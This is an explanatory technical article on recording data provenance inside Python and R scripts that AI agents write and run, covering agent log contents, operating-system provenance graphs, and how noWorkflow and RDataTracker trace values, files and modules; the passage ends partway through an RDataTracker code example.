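# Recording how data flows inside scripts that AI agents write and run

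## What is recorded when an agent runs a script it wrote?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, such as a command to run. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Agents do much of their work by writing a short program, or script, in a language such as Python or R and running it with a single command. The script may read dozens of files and change others, but the agent's log often contains only the command and any text the script printed.

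Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and which steps produced it. Language-level provenance capture creates this record from inside the running script, using the language's own parser, interpreter or libraries. Researchers built such tools for scientists, including noWorkflow for Python and RDataTracker for R, well before agents wrote many scripts.

Writing files and running Python are ordinary steps for agents that work in a terminal. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 commands that such agents used to act on their surroundings. Creating a file with `cat` made up 29.2 percent of them, and running Python made up 21.2 percent. Python's share looks smaller in everyday software work. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted 1,996,558 tool calls from real users' sessions, and 5.9 percent fell in the category that contains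 Python and build tools such as `cargo` and `npm`. The two papers' percentages are not directly comparable, because *SWE-chat*'s total also includes searches and other calls that change nothing. Counting calls also doesn't measure how much happens inside each one.

### One run and three records

Suppose a user asks an agent for the total value of all paid orders and the number of staff. The agent writes these eight lines to a file named `summary.py`:

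```python
import csv
orders = list(csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")))
staff = list(csv.DictReader(open("staff.csv")))
paid = [row for row in orders if row["status"] == "paid"]
total = sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in paid)
open("total.txt", "w").write(str(total))
open("headcount.txt", "w").write(str(len(staff)))
print("wrote 2 files")
```

The agent then runs `python summary.py` and gets back one line, `wrote 2 files`. In this example, `orders.csv` has four rows, three of them paid, with amounts of 100, 80 and 60, and `staff.csv` has twelve rows.

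The agent's log would contain the text of the script, because the agent wrote it, followed by the command and the returned line. This closely matches the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions, part of a common format for monitoring software, which record the tool's name, the arguments of the call and its result. Researchers who study agents use the same material. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 runs and uses a parser to pair each tool call with its output and classify it by operation and by the role of the target file. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which covers agents that reproduce social-science results, splits each shell command into parts and sorts them by their first word. It puts any part that starts with `python` or `Rscript` under "executing code" and does not analyze it further.

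A log may not record which files a script changes. In one setup from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent can access the code only through a shell tool that returns an exit code, the normal output and the error output. The tool's description says that it "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and suggests that the model run `git status` afterwards.

Settings can further reduce what is logged. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, by default redacts tool inputs and outputs from the traces it exports. An administrator can turn on recording of shell command output, but the software by default truncates that output at 60 KB, and it records no output entry for a call that raises an error. In the event log that Anthropic documents separately, the software truncates any argument string over 512 characters, so even a moderately long script would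 be cut off.

A recorder can also log the run at the operating-system level. To open a file or start another program, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". A recorder at this level would list one process, `python`, the files it opened for reading and the two it opened for writing. Linking these entries produces an operating-system provenance graph.

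Carata, Akoush and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this graph in *A Primer on Provenance*. The first is noise. The interpreter, the program that reads and executes Python source code, first loads its own modules from disk, and the graph links every output to those modules too. They call the second weakness the n-by-m problem. When a process reads n files and writes m files, system calls alone are not enough to determine which read affected which write, so the graph has to link every output to every input. In the example, `total.txt` would appear to depend on `staff.csv`, even though nothing in `staff.csv` affected it.

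A recorder inside the language follows the statements themselves. Its record of the run, a script trace, would look something like this in simplified form:

| Line | Result | Value | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `orders` | 4 rows | `orders.csv` |
| 3 | `staff` | 12 rows | `staff.csv` |
| 4 | `paid` | 3 rows | `orders` |
| 5 | `total` | 240.0 | `paid` |
| 6 | `total.txt` | "240.0" | `total` |
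| 7 | `headcount.txt` | "12" | `staff` |

A reader can follow `total.txt` back through `total` and `paid` to `orders.csv`, and `staff.csv` is not on that path. The recorded values also help a reader find errors. If the agent had written "Paid" with a capital letter in line 4, no rows would have matched and `total.txt` would contain 0, but the script would still have printed `wrote 2 files`. The trace would show zero rows at line 4, while the agent's log would differ by only one letter and the operating-system graph would not change.

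The same information can take the form of a graph. *Sharing and Preserving Computational Analyses for Posterity with encapsulator* (Pasquier, Lau and colleagues, 2018) includes one for a three-line R script that sets `x` to 1, sets `y` to 2 and adds them to get `z`. Each statement and each value is a node. Some arrows show the order in which the statements ran, and others connect each statement to the data it used and the data it generated.

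### Derivation and granularity

The last column of the table lists derivations, which are links recording that one value or file was computed from another. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard data model for provenance from the web standards body W3C, defines derivation more generally as turning one thing into another, updating it, or building something new based on it. An activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painting does not derive from paint that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. The first thing must have some influence on the second, but the standard does not specify how to establish that it did.

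Tools use different methods to decide which data influenced a result, and they make different errors. Pimentel, Freire and colleagues (2019) note in *A Survey on Collecting, Managing, and Analyzing Provenance from Scripts* that a tool which relies on simple relationships, such as which function called which, tends to report links where there was no influence. A tool that follows the data through each operation reports fewer false links but misses more real influences, because it covers only what happened in that run, not what could have happened under other conditions. In the small example, the `status` column determines which orders are included in the sum, but its own values are not added, so whether `total` derives from `status` depends on the definition the tool's designers chose.

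Granularity is the size of the unit recorded: a process, a function call, a statement, a variable, a table column or a single array element. In the table above the unit is the variable, so `paid` derives from `orders` as a whole. A finer record would name the three rows. A finer record is not always better, though. Murta, Braganholo and colleagues (2014), in *noWorkflow*, counted 156,086 function executions in a "very small and simple" 39-line weather script, including those inside the libraries it used. They concluded that recording everything would overwhelm the reader, while treating the script as a black box would hide which functions contributed to a result.

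### What the text prescribes and what the run did

A script's text sets out what should happen. Which parts ran, and with what values, is a separate matter. Writers on provenance call a description of the planned steps prospective provenance and a record of the steps actually taken retrospective provenance. Murta and colleagues found this pair too coarse for scripts and proposed three categories:

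- Definition provenance is the structure of the script, including its functions, their arguments and the calls it contains.
- Deployment provenance is the environment in which the script runs: the operating system, the environment variables and the libraries on which the script depends.
- Execution provenance is the log of the run, such as which functions ran, what arguments they received and what they returned.

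Murta and colleagues base their case for a separate deployment category on their weather script, which names four modules but depends on 703. If an installation updates one of the 703 between two runs, the same script can give a different result, and nothing in its text explains the change. They therefore regard deployment provenance as neither prospective nor retrospective. In a later survey, Pimentel, Freire and colleagues count it as prospective but keep the three names.

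A tool can extract definition provenance without running the script. It parses the source code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the code's expressions and statements. According to the Python documentation's *Python Abstract Syntax*, "each node represents a syntactic construct". Line 5 of the example becomes an assignment, with the name `total` on one side and a call to `sum` on the other, and further nodes below the call. The tree shows that line 5 adds something up, but it doesn't contain the value 240.

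Of these categories, an ordinary agent log covers definition best, since it usually includes the script. It has little on deployment, and for execution it has the line the script printed. Terms used in agent research can obscure this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "execution provenance" for a graph of an agent's whole run, whose units include reasoning steps, memory accesses and tool invocations. One run of `summary.py` could be a single node in such a graph.

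### Provenance that a program reports and provenance observed from outside

Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues (2006), in *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection*, distinguish disclosed provenance, which users or programs supply about their own work, from observed provenance, which a system infers from the operations it monitors, without their help. They had built an observing system into Linux and acknowledged its faults. Such a system may not have information about what the operations mean, so it must keep everything that might matter, and some of the links it keeps will be false. However, it covers all new data by default. Disclosed provenance carries more meaning but exists only where people use tools that supply it.

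A script written by an agent can emit its own monitoring records. Anthropic explains that when tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier to each shell command it starts, and any monitoring records the command emits appear beneath the tool call in the trace. A script that emits none adds nothing to the trace. The agent would have to write the reporting code along with the rest of the script, and the reader would have to trust what it reports. Carata and colleagues doubted whether disclosed provenance deserves trust in untrusted environments, and there is more reason for doubt when the same agent writes both the script and the report on it. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a declared command does not prove that the corresponding process executed, so even the log's entry for a command records only intent.

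Recorders inside the language can work without the author's cooperation. Instrumentation is code added to a program to record what it does as it runs. A tool can add it automatically, for instance by replacing the function that opens files with a version that also saves a copy of each file. A tool can also leave the script unchanged and use the language's tracing facility for debuggers and profilers. The survey by Pimentel, Freire and colleagues classes both methods as observed. Both are highly automatic, but they produce so much data that they slow the run and can overwhelm the user. In the survey's two other methods, the author adds recording calls by hand or a tool infers the links from the files left after the run. These methods require the user to specify what to collect. Like self-reporting, an automatic recorder inside the language typically runs in the same process as the script,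 where the script's own code can interfere with it.

### Where script recorders came from

These tools were developed because many scientists wrote their analyses as scripts, and so went without the record that a workflow management system would have kept. Such a system represents an analysis as a set of connected modules and stores what goes into and comes out of each one. Murta and colleagues attribute scientists' reluctance to use these systems to the steep learning curve and the time it takes to wrap outside libraries so that the system can call them. Scripting languages had simple syntax, gave immediate feedback and could join tools of different kinds.

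Pasquier and colleagues cite analyses of a single dataset on carbon in an Amazonian forest whose estimates differed by up to 140 percent. They argue that sharing the data and code is not enough to trace such differences, because neither captures what happened during the computation. Several research groups set out to give script users the kind of record that workflow users already had. One tool, noWorkflow (short for "not only Workflow"), works on unmodified Python scripts. *YesWorkflow* (2015) presents a complementary tool that reads simple annotations in a script and draws the planned workflow from them. By 2019 this work had grown into a small field. *Scripts Provenance*, DEW-UFF's companion page to the survey, lists 27 approaches described in 53 papers.

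Existing tools for tracing scripts were designed for a scientist who knows what the script is for and runs it many times with small changes. An agent may write a script, run it once and move on, and the person who later has to find out what happened may never have seen the code. So it is unclear how much of the older work applies to agents' scripts. A script trace should be more detailed than an operating-system graph, but how detailed are the traces from existing tools, and are they easier for a person to read? How much time and storage does recording take? Is the record still accurate and complete when an agent writes the script, which may call other programs that the recorder cannot follow? A trace that keeps earlier copies of files might also help undo what a script did, if it kept the right copies.

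## How does noWorkflow follow values through a Python script?

To record a script with noWorkflow, a user types `now run script.py` instead of `python script.py`. The developers call each recorded run a trial, and the tool saves its record in a `.noworkflow` directory next to the script.

noWorkflow's recording method has changed twice since its developers first described the tool in 2014. Version 0 recorded function calls, version 1 could also record variables, and version 2 records the value of nearly every expression in the script. This history comes from *Provenance from Scripts* (Pimentel, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Universidade Federal Fluminense in Brazil. Pimentel explains in detail how versions 1 and 2 work and openly discusses why version 1 fell short, but the thesis is not an outside assessment because Pimentel developed both versions.

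### The happy numbers script

Pimentel explains the differences with a short script about happy numbers. To test a number, one adds up the squares of its digits, does the same with the sum, and carries on. The number is happy if this eventually gives 1. In the script, a function named `process` repeats the summing until a single digit remains. A function named `show` returns "happy number" if that digit is 1 or 7, and "unhappy number" otherwise. The last four lines put the two together:

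```python
final = process(n)      # line 21
if DRY_RUN:             # line 22
    final = 7           # line 23
print(show(final))      # line 24
```

In the run that Pimentel recorded, `n` was 10 and `DRY_RUN` was true. `process(10)` added 1² and 0² and returned 1, which line 21 stored in `final`. Line 23 then set `final` to 7, and `show(7)` returned "happy number". The printed text therefore did not depend on `process(n)`. A reader can't tell this from the output, because `show(1)` would have returned the same text.

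### Version 0: calls and returns

Python lets a program register a function that the interpreter runs whenever another function starts or returns. Programmers use this facility, called a profiler, to find the slow parts of their code. noWorkflow 0 used it to build a tree of activations. An activation is one execution of a function, or of the script itself, and its parent is the activation that called it. For each activation, the tool recorded the arguments, the return value, the time taken and the position in the sequence of calls.

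For the happy numbers run, such a record would contain an activation of `process` with the argument 10 and the return value 1, followed by an activation of `show` with the argument 7 and the return value "happy number". The record would not include where the 7 came from. A reader could only infer from the order of the calls that the result of `show` depended on what `process` returned. Pimentel points out that this inference is correct when `DRY_RUN` is false, because `final` then keeps its value from line 21. When `DRY_RUN` is true, the inference produces a false link.

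The same inference would be wrong for `summary.py`, the example in the previous section. That script reads `staff.csv` before it adds up the orders, so inferring from the order of calls would falsely link `total.txt` to `staff.csv`, as the operating-system graph does. Recording calls captures arguments and return values that the graph lacks, but it does not show which input affected which output.

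A profiler also misses any computation that is not a function call. In a 2017 demonstration, Murta and colleagues used the line `months = np.arange(12) + 1`. The function `arange`, from the numerical library NumPy, returns the whole numbers from 0 to 11, and the script then adds 1 to each. A record of calls includes the numbers from 0 to 11 but not the numbers from 1 to 12 that the rest of the script uses.

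noWorkflow also had trouble matching each call to the right source code. The happy numbers script defines `show` twice, first as a function that does nothing and then, on line 15, as the working version. According to Pimentel, the profiler's event gave noWorkflow only the name `show`, so the tool could not tell for certain which definition was called.

### Version 1: lines and bytecode

noWorkflow 1 kept the profiler as its default and added a finer mode that users could switch on. This mode used Python's tracing facility, which exists mainly for debuggers and produces an event for every line that runs, as well as for calls and returns.

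A line event shows that a line ran, but not which variables it used. noWorkflow 1 identified those by analyzing the script's bytecode, the lower-level instructions that Python compiles source code into before running it. These instructions show which variables each line reads and sets. The tool linked each variable a line read to the last line that set it, so it could trace a result back to the lines that contributed to it. This technique is called program slicing.

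On the happy numbers script, this removes the false link. Line 24 reads `final`, which was last set on line 23, to 7, so the search never reaches the assignment on line 21. In the NumPy example, the finer mode also records `months` with its real contents, the numbers from 1 to 12.

Pimentel lists several faults that led to the next redesign:

- Python reports lines, so the tool could not properly handle an operation that the programmer had split over several lines.
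- It was also imprecise about lines that contain several operations. Line 11 of the happy numbers script, `new_number += int(char) ** 2`, converts a character to a number, squares it and adds the square to a running total, all in one line.
- Reading an item from a list, or an attribute from an object, is a separate operation within a line. This made it hard to record which item a result came from.
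- Lines inside outside libraries also triggered events. They slowed the run even when the user was interested only in the script.
- Python's developers do not keep the bytecode stable. It can change even in a patch release, the smallest kind of update, and such a change could break noWorkflow.

One of the project's public bug reports appears to show an example of the last fault. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / gems-uff/noworkflow issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's bug reports and proposed changes, includes a report from about 2019 titled "KeyError: 'CALL_FUNCTION_VAR'". CALL_FUNCTION_VAR is a bytecode instruction that Python 3.6 removed. PyPI's *noworkflow 1.9.3*, the page for the July 2017 release on Python's public package index, listed support for only Python 2.7 and 3.5.

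### Version 2: recording code inside every expression

noWorkflow 2 dropped both the profiler and the tracer. It parses the script into an abstract syntax tree, inserts recording code into the tree, and compiles the altered tree straight to bytecode. The user's file stays as it was. When Python runs the compiled script, it runs the recording code along with the rest, so the tool no longer has to work out afterwards which event belongs to which piece of source code.

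For this to work, noWorkflow needs the exact position of each expression in the file. Before version 3.8, Python's syntax tree gave only partial positions, so Pimentel wrote a separate library, PyPosAST, which goes through the source text and fills in the first and last line and column of every element. Pimentel calls each element a code component. A component may contain others. For example, `x + 1` is a component, and so are the `x` and the `1` inside it. A script, function or class definition is a component that holds a block of code, and Pimentel calls this kind of component a code block. The two functions named `show` are different code blocks with different numbers, so their shared name no longer causes confusion.

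Line 24 of the happy numbers script, `print(show(final))`, becomes something like this:

```python
rec.call("C4", print)(
    rec.argument("A4")(
        rec.call("C5", show)(
            rec.argument("A5")(final))))
```

This is a simplified version. Here `rec` is noWorkflow's recording object, and labels such as `C5` identify code components. The real code also passes along the current activation, so that the tool can place each new activation under its parent. Python works through the line as follows:

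1. It runs `rec.call("C4", print)`, which opens an activation for `print`.
2. It runs `rec.call("C5", show)`, which opens an activation for `show`.
3. It looks up `final`, gets 7, and passes the 7 through `rec.argument`, which records it as the argument of `show`.
4. It runs `show` itself, and noWorkflow records the returned text as the value of `show(final)`.
5. It passes that text through the outer `rec.argument` to `print`.

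Pimentel calls each recorded value an evaluation, meaning one value that one piece of source code, or code component, produced at one moment. A code component can have many evaluations. For example, the loop variable `char` goes through the digits of 10, so it has two evaluations, "1" and "0". Every activation is also an evaluation, usually of a function call and otherwise of a class definition or the script itself.

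noWorkflow 2 links evaluations with two types of dependency. A reference dependency means that two evaluations stand for the same object in memory. The assignment `final = 7` creates one between `final` and `7`. A derivation dependency means that the script computed one value from another. In `int(char) ** 2`, the square has a derivation dependency on `int(char)` and another on `2`. The difference matters for objects that can change. If two names refer to one list, a change made through either name affects both, whereas a number computed from the list earlier stays as it was.

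noWorkflow creates a new evaluation each time the script sets or reads `final`, and it has no separate table for variables. For each activation, it keeps a map from each name to its current evaluation. Line 21 adds an evaluation of `final` to the map, and line 23 replaces it with a new one. When line 24 reads `final`, noWorkflow looks up the name and adds a reference dependency on the evaluation from line 23.

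The facts below are a simplified selection of those that noWorkflow stored for this run. Times are in seconds from the start of the trial.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Code component 101 | The call `process(n)` on line 21, columns 8 to 18 |
| Activation 13 | `process`, using code block 19, started at 0.17251 |
| Evaluation 13 | Component 101 produced `1` at 0.17312 |
| Code component 119 | The call `show(final)` on line 24, columns 6 to 17 |
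| Activation 53 | `show`, using code block 73, started at 0.17323 |
| Evaluation 53 | Component 119 produced `'happy number'` at 0.17337 |

Code block 73 is the second definition of `show`, the one that ran. An activation and its evaluation have the same number because they describe the same call. From evaluation 53, the dependencies lead back to `final` on line 24, then to `final` on line 23, and end at the 7. Evaluation 13, the result of `process(n)`, came earlier in the run but is not on this path.

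The text "happy number" is written out in the body of `show`, and the argument only decides whether the function returns that text or the other one. The link from 7 to the printed text therefore depends on a test, `number not in (1, 7)`, rather than on arithmetic. The `status` column in `summary.py` presents the same difficulty, because it selects orders without being added up. Pimentel's graph of the run includes the test, and the list that Ecosyste.ms copied contains an old, now closed bug report about collecting dependencies on loops and conditions, so the developers evidently want a condition to count as an influence. By that standard `DRY_RUN` also influenced the output, and Pimentel explains that the graph omits it only because the chosen display mode filters it out.

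It is not known how often version 2 gets dependencies right. The evaluations Pimentel lists cover storage, running time and the history of trials, but none counts false or missing links across a set of scripts. There is some indirect evidence, since other researchers have built on the recorded dependencies. Pimentel cites a 2019 project by Linhares and colleagues that used them to reduce the number of questions a user has to answer before a debugging tool finds a bug.

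### Lists and objects that change in place

Scripts often change a list without creating a new one, and several names may refer to that list. Pimentel uses the Floyd-Warshall algorithm to show what this means for a recorder. The algorithm finds the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. It starts from a table of direct distances, here with 10,000 standing for "no direct connection":

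| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 0 |

The script stores this table as a list of three rows and gives it two names, `dist` and `result`. It also names the last row `disti`. The path from 2 to 1 through 0 has length 2 + 1 = 3, so the script replaces the 10,000 in that row with 3. The assignment uses only the name `disti`, but it also changes the contents of `dist` and `result`.

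The W3C's PROV model, introduced in the previous section, handles this badly because it treats every recorded thing as fixed. A changed list has to appear as a new thing, with a new link to each of its items. The recorder must then repeat this for every other name that leads to the list. Pimentel calculates the cost of assigning one item in a list with *N* items and *R* references to it:

| Model | Extra statements for one assignment | With *N* = 3 and *R* = 3 |
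|---|---|---|
| PROV | (3 + *N*) × *R* | 18 |
| PROV-Dictionary | 4 × *R* | 12 |
| Versioned-PROV | 2 | 2 |

PROV-Dictionary, an extension of PROV, records only the changed item, but still does so for every reference to the list. The figures for both are minimums, because a list may be an item in another list, which would then also need updating.

For lists, other collections and objects, noWorkflow 2 uses Versioned-PROV, the extension that Pimentel and colleagues designed. It relies on reference dependencies and on checkpoints, which put events in order. noWorkflow 2 uses the time elapsed since the trial began as the checkpoint, while the worked example uses whole numbers. In the example, the record at checkpoint 2 has the values 2, 10,000 and 0 in the last row of the table. At checkpoint 36, one new entry puts 3 in position 1, counting from 0. A program can reconstruct the row at any checkpoint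 by applying all the entries up to that point, which gives 2, 10,000, 0 for checkpoint 35 and 2, 3, 0 for checkpoint 36.

The new entry also applies when the script reaches the row through `dist` or `result`, because all evaluations connected by reference dependencies share the same items.

Such a record can also provide information that a script's output leaves out. The example script ends by printing `result[0][2]`, the length of the shortest route from 0 to 2, which is 3. The algorithm does not keep the routes, but the record shows that the 3 derives from `result[0][1]` and `result[1][2]`, the distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. So the shortest route must go through 1.

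For the whole run, Versioned-PROV needed 413 statements, compared with 476 for PROV-Dictionary and 547 for plain PROV. The difference is modest because most statements in such a small example don't involve lists. It should grow with longer lists and more references. But queries take more work, since a program has to rebuild the state of each list from its entries. Inserting an item at the front of a list also takes a lot of recording, because every other item moves to a new position. In a script that runs several tasks in parallel, the recorder would have to keep the checkpoints in a single agreed order.

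noWorkflow 2 does not yet apply this model everywhere. It has no rule for built-in methods such as `list.append`, the usual way of adding an item to the end of a list. The tool can pick up the added item later, when the script reads it with square brackets, but the record may then be wrong about when the item entered the list. Since Python programmers use `append` constantly, this is a significant gap. Pimentel suggests closing it with a rule for each such method.

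Another weakness is that noWorkflow, by default, saves a text version of every value it records, so an expression like `a[1]` leads it to save all of `a` as well as the single item. For a long list, this cancels the savings that Versioned-PROV was meant to bring. Users can turn off the saving of values, but the record then lacks them.

### Files

All three versions replace Python's built-in `open` function with one that also records the file's name, the time and whether the script opened the file for reading or writing. Murta and colleagues explain that noWorkflow also copies the file's contents before and after the script uses it. noWorkflow 2 also replaces the `open` functions in the standard modules `io`, `os` and `codecs`. It would miss files that a library opens from its own compiled code without calling any of these functions.

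noWorkflow puts the copies in a content store inside the `.noworkflow` directory. It names each copy after its SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters computed from the contents. The first two characters name the folder, and the rest name the file. Identical files have the same hash, so the store keeps only one copy of them. Even a small change to a file produces a new hash and a full new copy. To save space, users of versions 1 and 2 can instead choose a store based on the version-control system Git. The `restore` command uses the copies to bring back files from an earlier trial.

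noWorkflow treats each input file as a single unit. For `summary.py`, it could record that `orders` came from `orders.csv`, but not which lines of the file produced the three paid orders. It does not record network traffic or database access directly either. According to Murta and colleagues, what appears in the record is the function that the script called to reach the network or the database.

### Modules

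Before running a script, noWorkflow 0 and 1 used Python's standard `modulefinder` tool to list the modules the script depended on. The tool looked for import statements, loaded the modules they named, and searched those for more imports. The sample output for release 1.9.3 on PyPI mentions 1,369 modules for one small demonstration script.

Pimentel found that this approach recorded the wrong modules. If a script uses one graphics library when it is installed and a second one otherwise, `modulefinder` would list both. It would also list a debugging module that the script imports only inside a function it never calls. But it missed modules that a script loads by passing their names to a function as text.

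Searching in advance could even change a script's results. Importing Seaborn, a library for statistical charts, changed how charts drawn with another library, Matplotlib, looked. If a script compared charts from before and after that import, the comparison would fail because the search would have loaded Seaborn before the script started. The search was also so slow that a viewer at one demonstration thought the script had frozen.

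noWorkflow 2 uses an import hook instead. Python keeps a list of the objects it consults when a script asks for a module, and noWorkflow puts its own object at the top. The object records the module and then loads it in the normal way. The record therefore contains only the modules that the script really loaded, in the order in which it loaded them, and the delay is spread over the run. The hook depends on Python's import system, which changed completely between Python 2 and 3, so the developers had to write it twice. The record may also be too short for someone who wants to modify the script later, because a modified script may need modules that the original run never touched.

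noWorkflow 2 still records environment variables, the named settings that a program receives from the system, using the older method of copying them all at the start. The copy therefore includes many variables that the script never uses and misses any change during the run.

### The database

noWorkflow stores its record, except for the contents of files and code blocks, in an SQLite database, a single file that other programs can query. Version 2 has separate tables for code components, code blocks, activations, evaluations, dependencies, the items of collections, file accesses and modules. Every evaluation points to the code component that produced it. Version 1 stored function calls and function definitions in separate tables, connected only by the function's name.

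The new arrangement also works when a script gives a function a second name, which makes matching by name fail. For example, a script may set `number = int` and then call `number('3')`. Version 1 would record a call to `int`, although `int` does not appear on the line with the call. Version 2 records both the call as written, `number('3')`, and the function that ran, `int`.

### Does noWorkflow stop at functions?

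Recent papers still describe noWorkflow as a recorder of function calls. In *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation*, Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed (2026) list its granularity as "Function" in a table of related systems. They write that it "targets user-defined functions rather than every arithmetic operation inside them", so a call that performs thousands of calculations appears as one node. However, the only work on noWorkflow they cite is the 2014 paper on version 0.

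The description fits version 0 and the default mode of version 1, but not version 2 or version 1's optional finer mode, which recorded variables. In the happy numbers script, version 2 records the squaring in `int(char) ** 2` as a separate evaluation each time the loop runs, with links to the two values that went into it. The confusion is understandable because Murta and colleagues still list profiling among the tool's techniques on the current PyPI page, although Pimentel explains that version 2 no longer uses it to record execution.

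As Abramyan and colleagues point out, noWorkflow cannot follow values inside code it cannot rewrite. Version 2 needs a module's source code to insert its recording calls. Many numerical libraries do their arithmetic in compiled code, so when a script uses NumPy to add up a million numbers, noWorkflow records only one call and one result. The user can also choose whether a trial covers the main script alone, the user's own modules too, or all Python modules, and can limit how many levels of nested calls to record.

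### The current release

In June 2026 the latest noWorkflow release on PyPI was 2.1.2. Its page shows that the developers uploaded it with Python 3.13.7, which came out in August 2025, so the release is no older than that. Trials now have long unique identifiers instead of the numbers 1, 2, 3 used in the thesis, and users can exchange trials through a server.

The supported versions of Python are less clear. Murta and colleagues specify Python 3.8 for installation with `pip`, Python's standard installer, and warn that `pip` may install an older version of noWorkflow. Python's developers stopped supporting 3.8 in October 2024. To get the newest stable version of noWorkflow, users have to download the source code, which the noWorkflow team tested with Python 3.12.4.

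A small group maintains noWorkflow, and changes come slowly. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / gems-uff / noworkflow issue stats* counted nine new issues and five proposed code changes in the year to mid-2025. Automated accounts submitted two of the five proposals, and the team merged one. Over the project's life, issues took more than a year to close on average.

The issues open in mid-2025 concern ordinary parts of Python. Ecosyste.ms lists requests to support newer Python versions and to collect `match` statements, type hints and asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. Pimentel designed version 2 to skip syntax it does not recognize, so these missing features should leave gaps in the record without stopping the script. More serious open reports include an error when one class builds on another and wrong values for f-strings, which are text with embedded expressions.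 Release 2.1.2 came out after this list and may have fixed some of these faults.

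## How does RDataTracker trace an R script?

RDataTracker does for R roughly what noWorkflow does for Python. It is an add-on package for R, a language that many scientists use for statistics and charts. The first version, from 2014, required scientists to add many recording commands to their scripts. The version that Lerner, Boose and Perez (2018) describe in *Using Introspection to Collect Provenance in R* works on unmodified scripts. A user types `ddg.run("script.R")`, and the tool runs the script and saves the record.

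Introspection is a program's ability to examine its own code and state as it runs. R code can find out, for example, which variables a parsed statement mentions or what expression a caller passed to a function. Lerner, Boose and Perez acknowledge that modifying the R interpreter would have made this information easier to collect, but they wrote a package so that scientists could keep using standard R.

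### From statements to a graph

In R, the `summary.py` example might look like this:

```r
orders <- read.csv("orders.csv")                        # line 1
staff <- read.csv("staff.csv")                          # line 2
paid <- orders[orders$status == "paid", ]               # line 3
total <- sum(paid$amount)                               # line 4
writeLines(as.character(total), "total.txt")            # line 5
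writeLines(as.character(nrow(staff)), "headcount.txt")  # line 6
```

RDataTracker first parses the whole script. For each statement, it lists the variables that the statement uses and sets, and notes any calls to functions that handle files or draw plots. It then goes through the statements in order:

1. It passes the statement to `eval`, R's function for running parsed code.
2. It adds a node for the executed statement, with an edge from the statement before it.
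3. It finds the current node of each variable that the statement used, and adds an edge from that node to the statement.
4. It creates a node for each variable that the statement set, and adds an edge from the statement to the new node.

Line 3 uses `orders` and sets `paid`, so the tool connects the `orders` node from line 1 to the statement, and the statement to a new `paid` node. If a later line set `paid` again, the tool would create another `paid` node for that line, and further uses would link to that one.

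Two functions can each have their own `x`, so RDataTracker looks up each node by name and scope, the part of the program in which the name applies. It starts in the current scope and searches outward until it finds the variable. If the variable existed before the script started, the tool creates a node for it and marks it as coming from the pre-existing environment.

Listing the variables in advance saves time when a statement runs many times in a loop. But parsing doesn't always show which variables a statement will change. An assignment inside an `if` statement may never happen, so RDataTracker keeps such variables on a separate "possibly modified" list until the statement has run.

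R's warnings often don't make clear which statement caused them. RDataTracker catches each warning and error during `eval`, adds a node for the message, and links that node to the statement responsible.

### The Data Derivation Graph

The result is a Data Derivation Graph, a record of one run of the script. Procedure nodes represent executed statements, and data nodes represent values, files, web addresses and error messages. Control-flow edges show the order of execution. Data-flow edges are either input edges, from data to the statement that used it, or output edges, from a statement to the data it produced. Each part has a counterpart in PROV, the W3C's provenance model:

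| Data Derivation Graph | PROV |
|---|---|
| Procedure node | `activity` |
| Data node | `entity` |
| Control-flow edge | `wasInformedBy` |
| Input edge | `used` |
| Output edge | `wasGeneratedBy` |

A reader could go back from `total.txt` to `orders.csv` through lines 5, 4, 3 and 1 of the R script. As in the Python trace, this path doesn't include `staff.csv`.

The graph has no edges between data nodes. A reader infers that `paid` derives from `orders` because line 3 used `orders` and produced `paid`. Readers of an operating-system graph make the same inference about a whole process. The inference is much safer for a single statement with few inputs and one output, but it becomes less reliable when one statement covers a lot of work, such as a long loop.

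Extra procedure nodes, called start and finish nodes, mark the beginning and end of the script, of function calls, and of blocks of code inside loops and `if` statements. DDG Explorer, the viewer for these graphs, can collapse everything between a start node and its finish node into a single node. This helps with large graphs, although Lerner, Boose and Perez expected few scientists, if any, to want to examine them.

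RDataTracker saves the graph as PROV-JSON, which expresses PROV in the common text format JSON. *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (2020) describes PROV-JSON as a W3C member submission that never went through standardization but has gained traction. In PROV, data-flow edges point backward, from a result to the statement that produced it. DDG Explorer shows them in the order of execution instead because scientists found that more intuitive.

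### Inside functions and loops

`eval` runs each statement as a whole. If the statement calls a function or contains a loop, RDataTracker regains control only when all the work inside has finished. To record the individual steps, the tool has to insert its own calls into the code before the run. Lerner, Boose and Perez show the method on a small function that squares a number. It would work the same way on a function that adds up the paid orders:

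```r
total_paid <- function(rows) {
  paid <- rows[rows$status == "paid", ]
  return(sum(paid$amount))
}
```

RDataTracker would replace this with an annotated version, roughly as follows:

```r
total_paid <- function(rows) {
  if (ddg.should.run.annotated("total_paid")) {
    ddg.function()
    ddg.eval("paid <- rows[rows$status == 'paid', ]")
    return(ddg.return.value(ddg.eval("sum(paid$amount)")))
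  } else {
    paid <- rows[rows$status == "paid", ]
    return(sum(paid$amount))
  }
}
```

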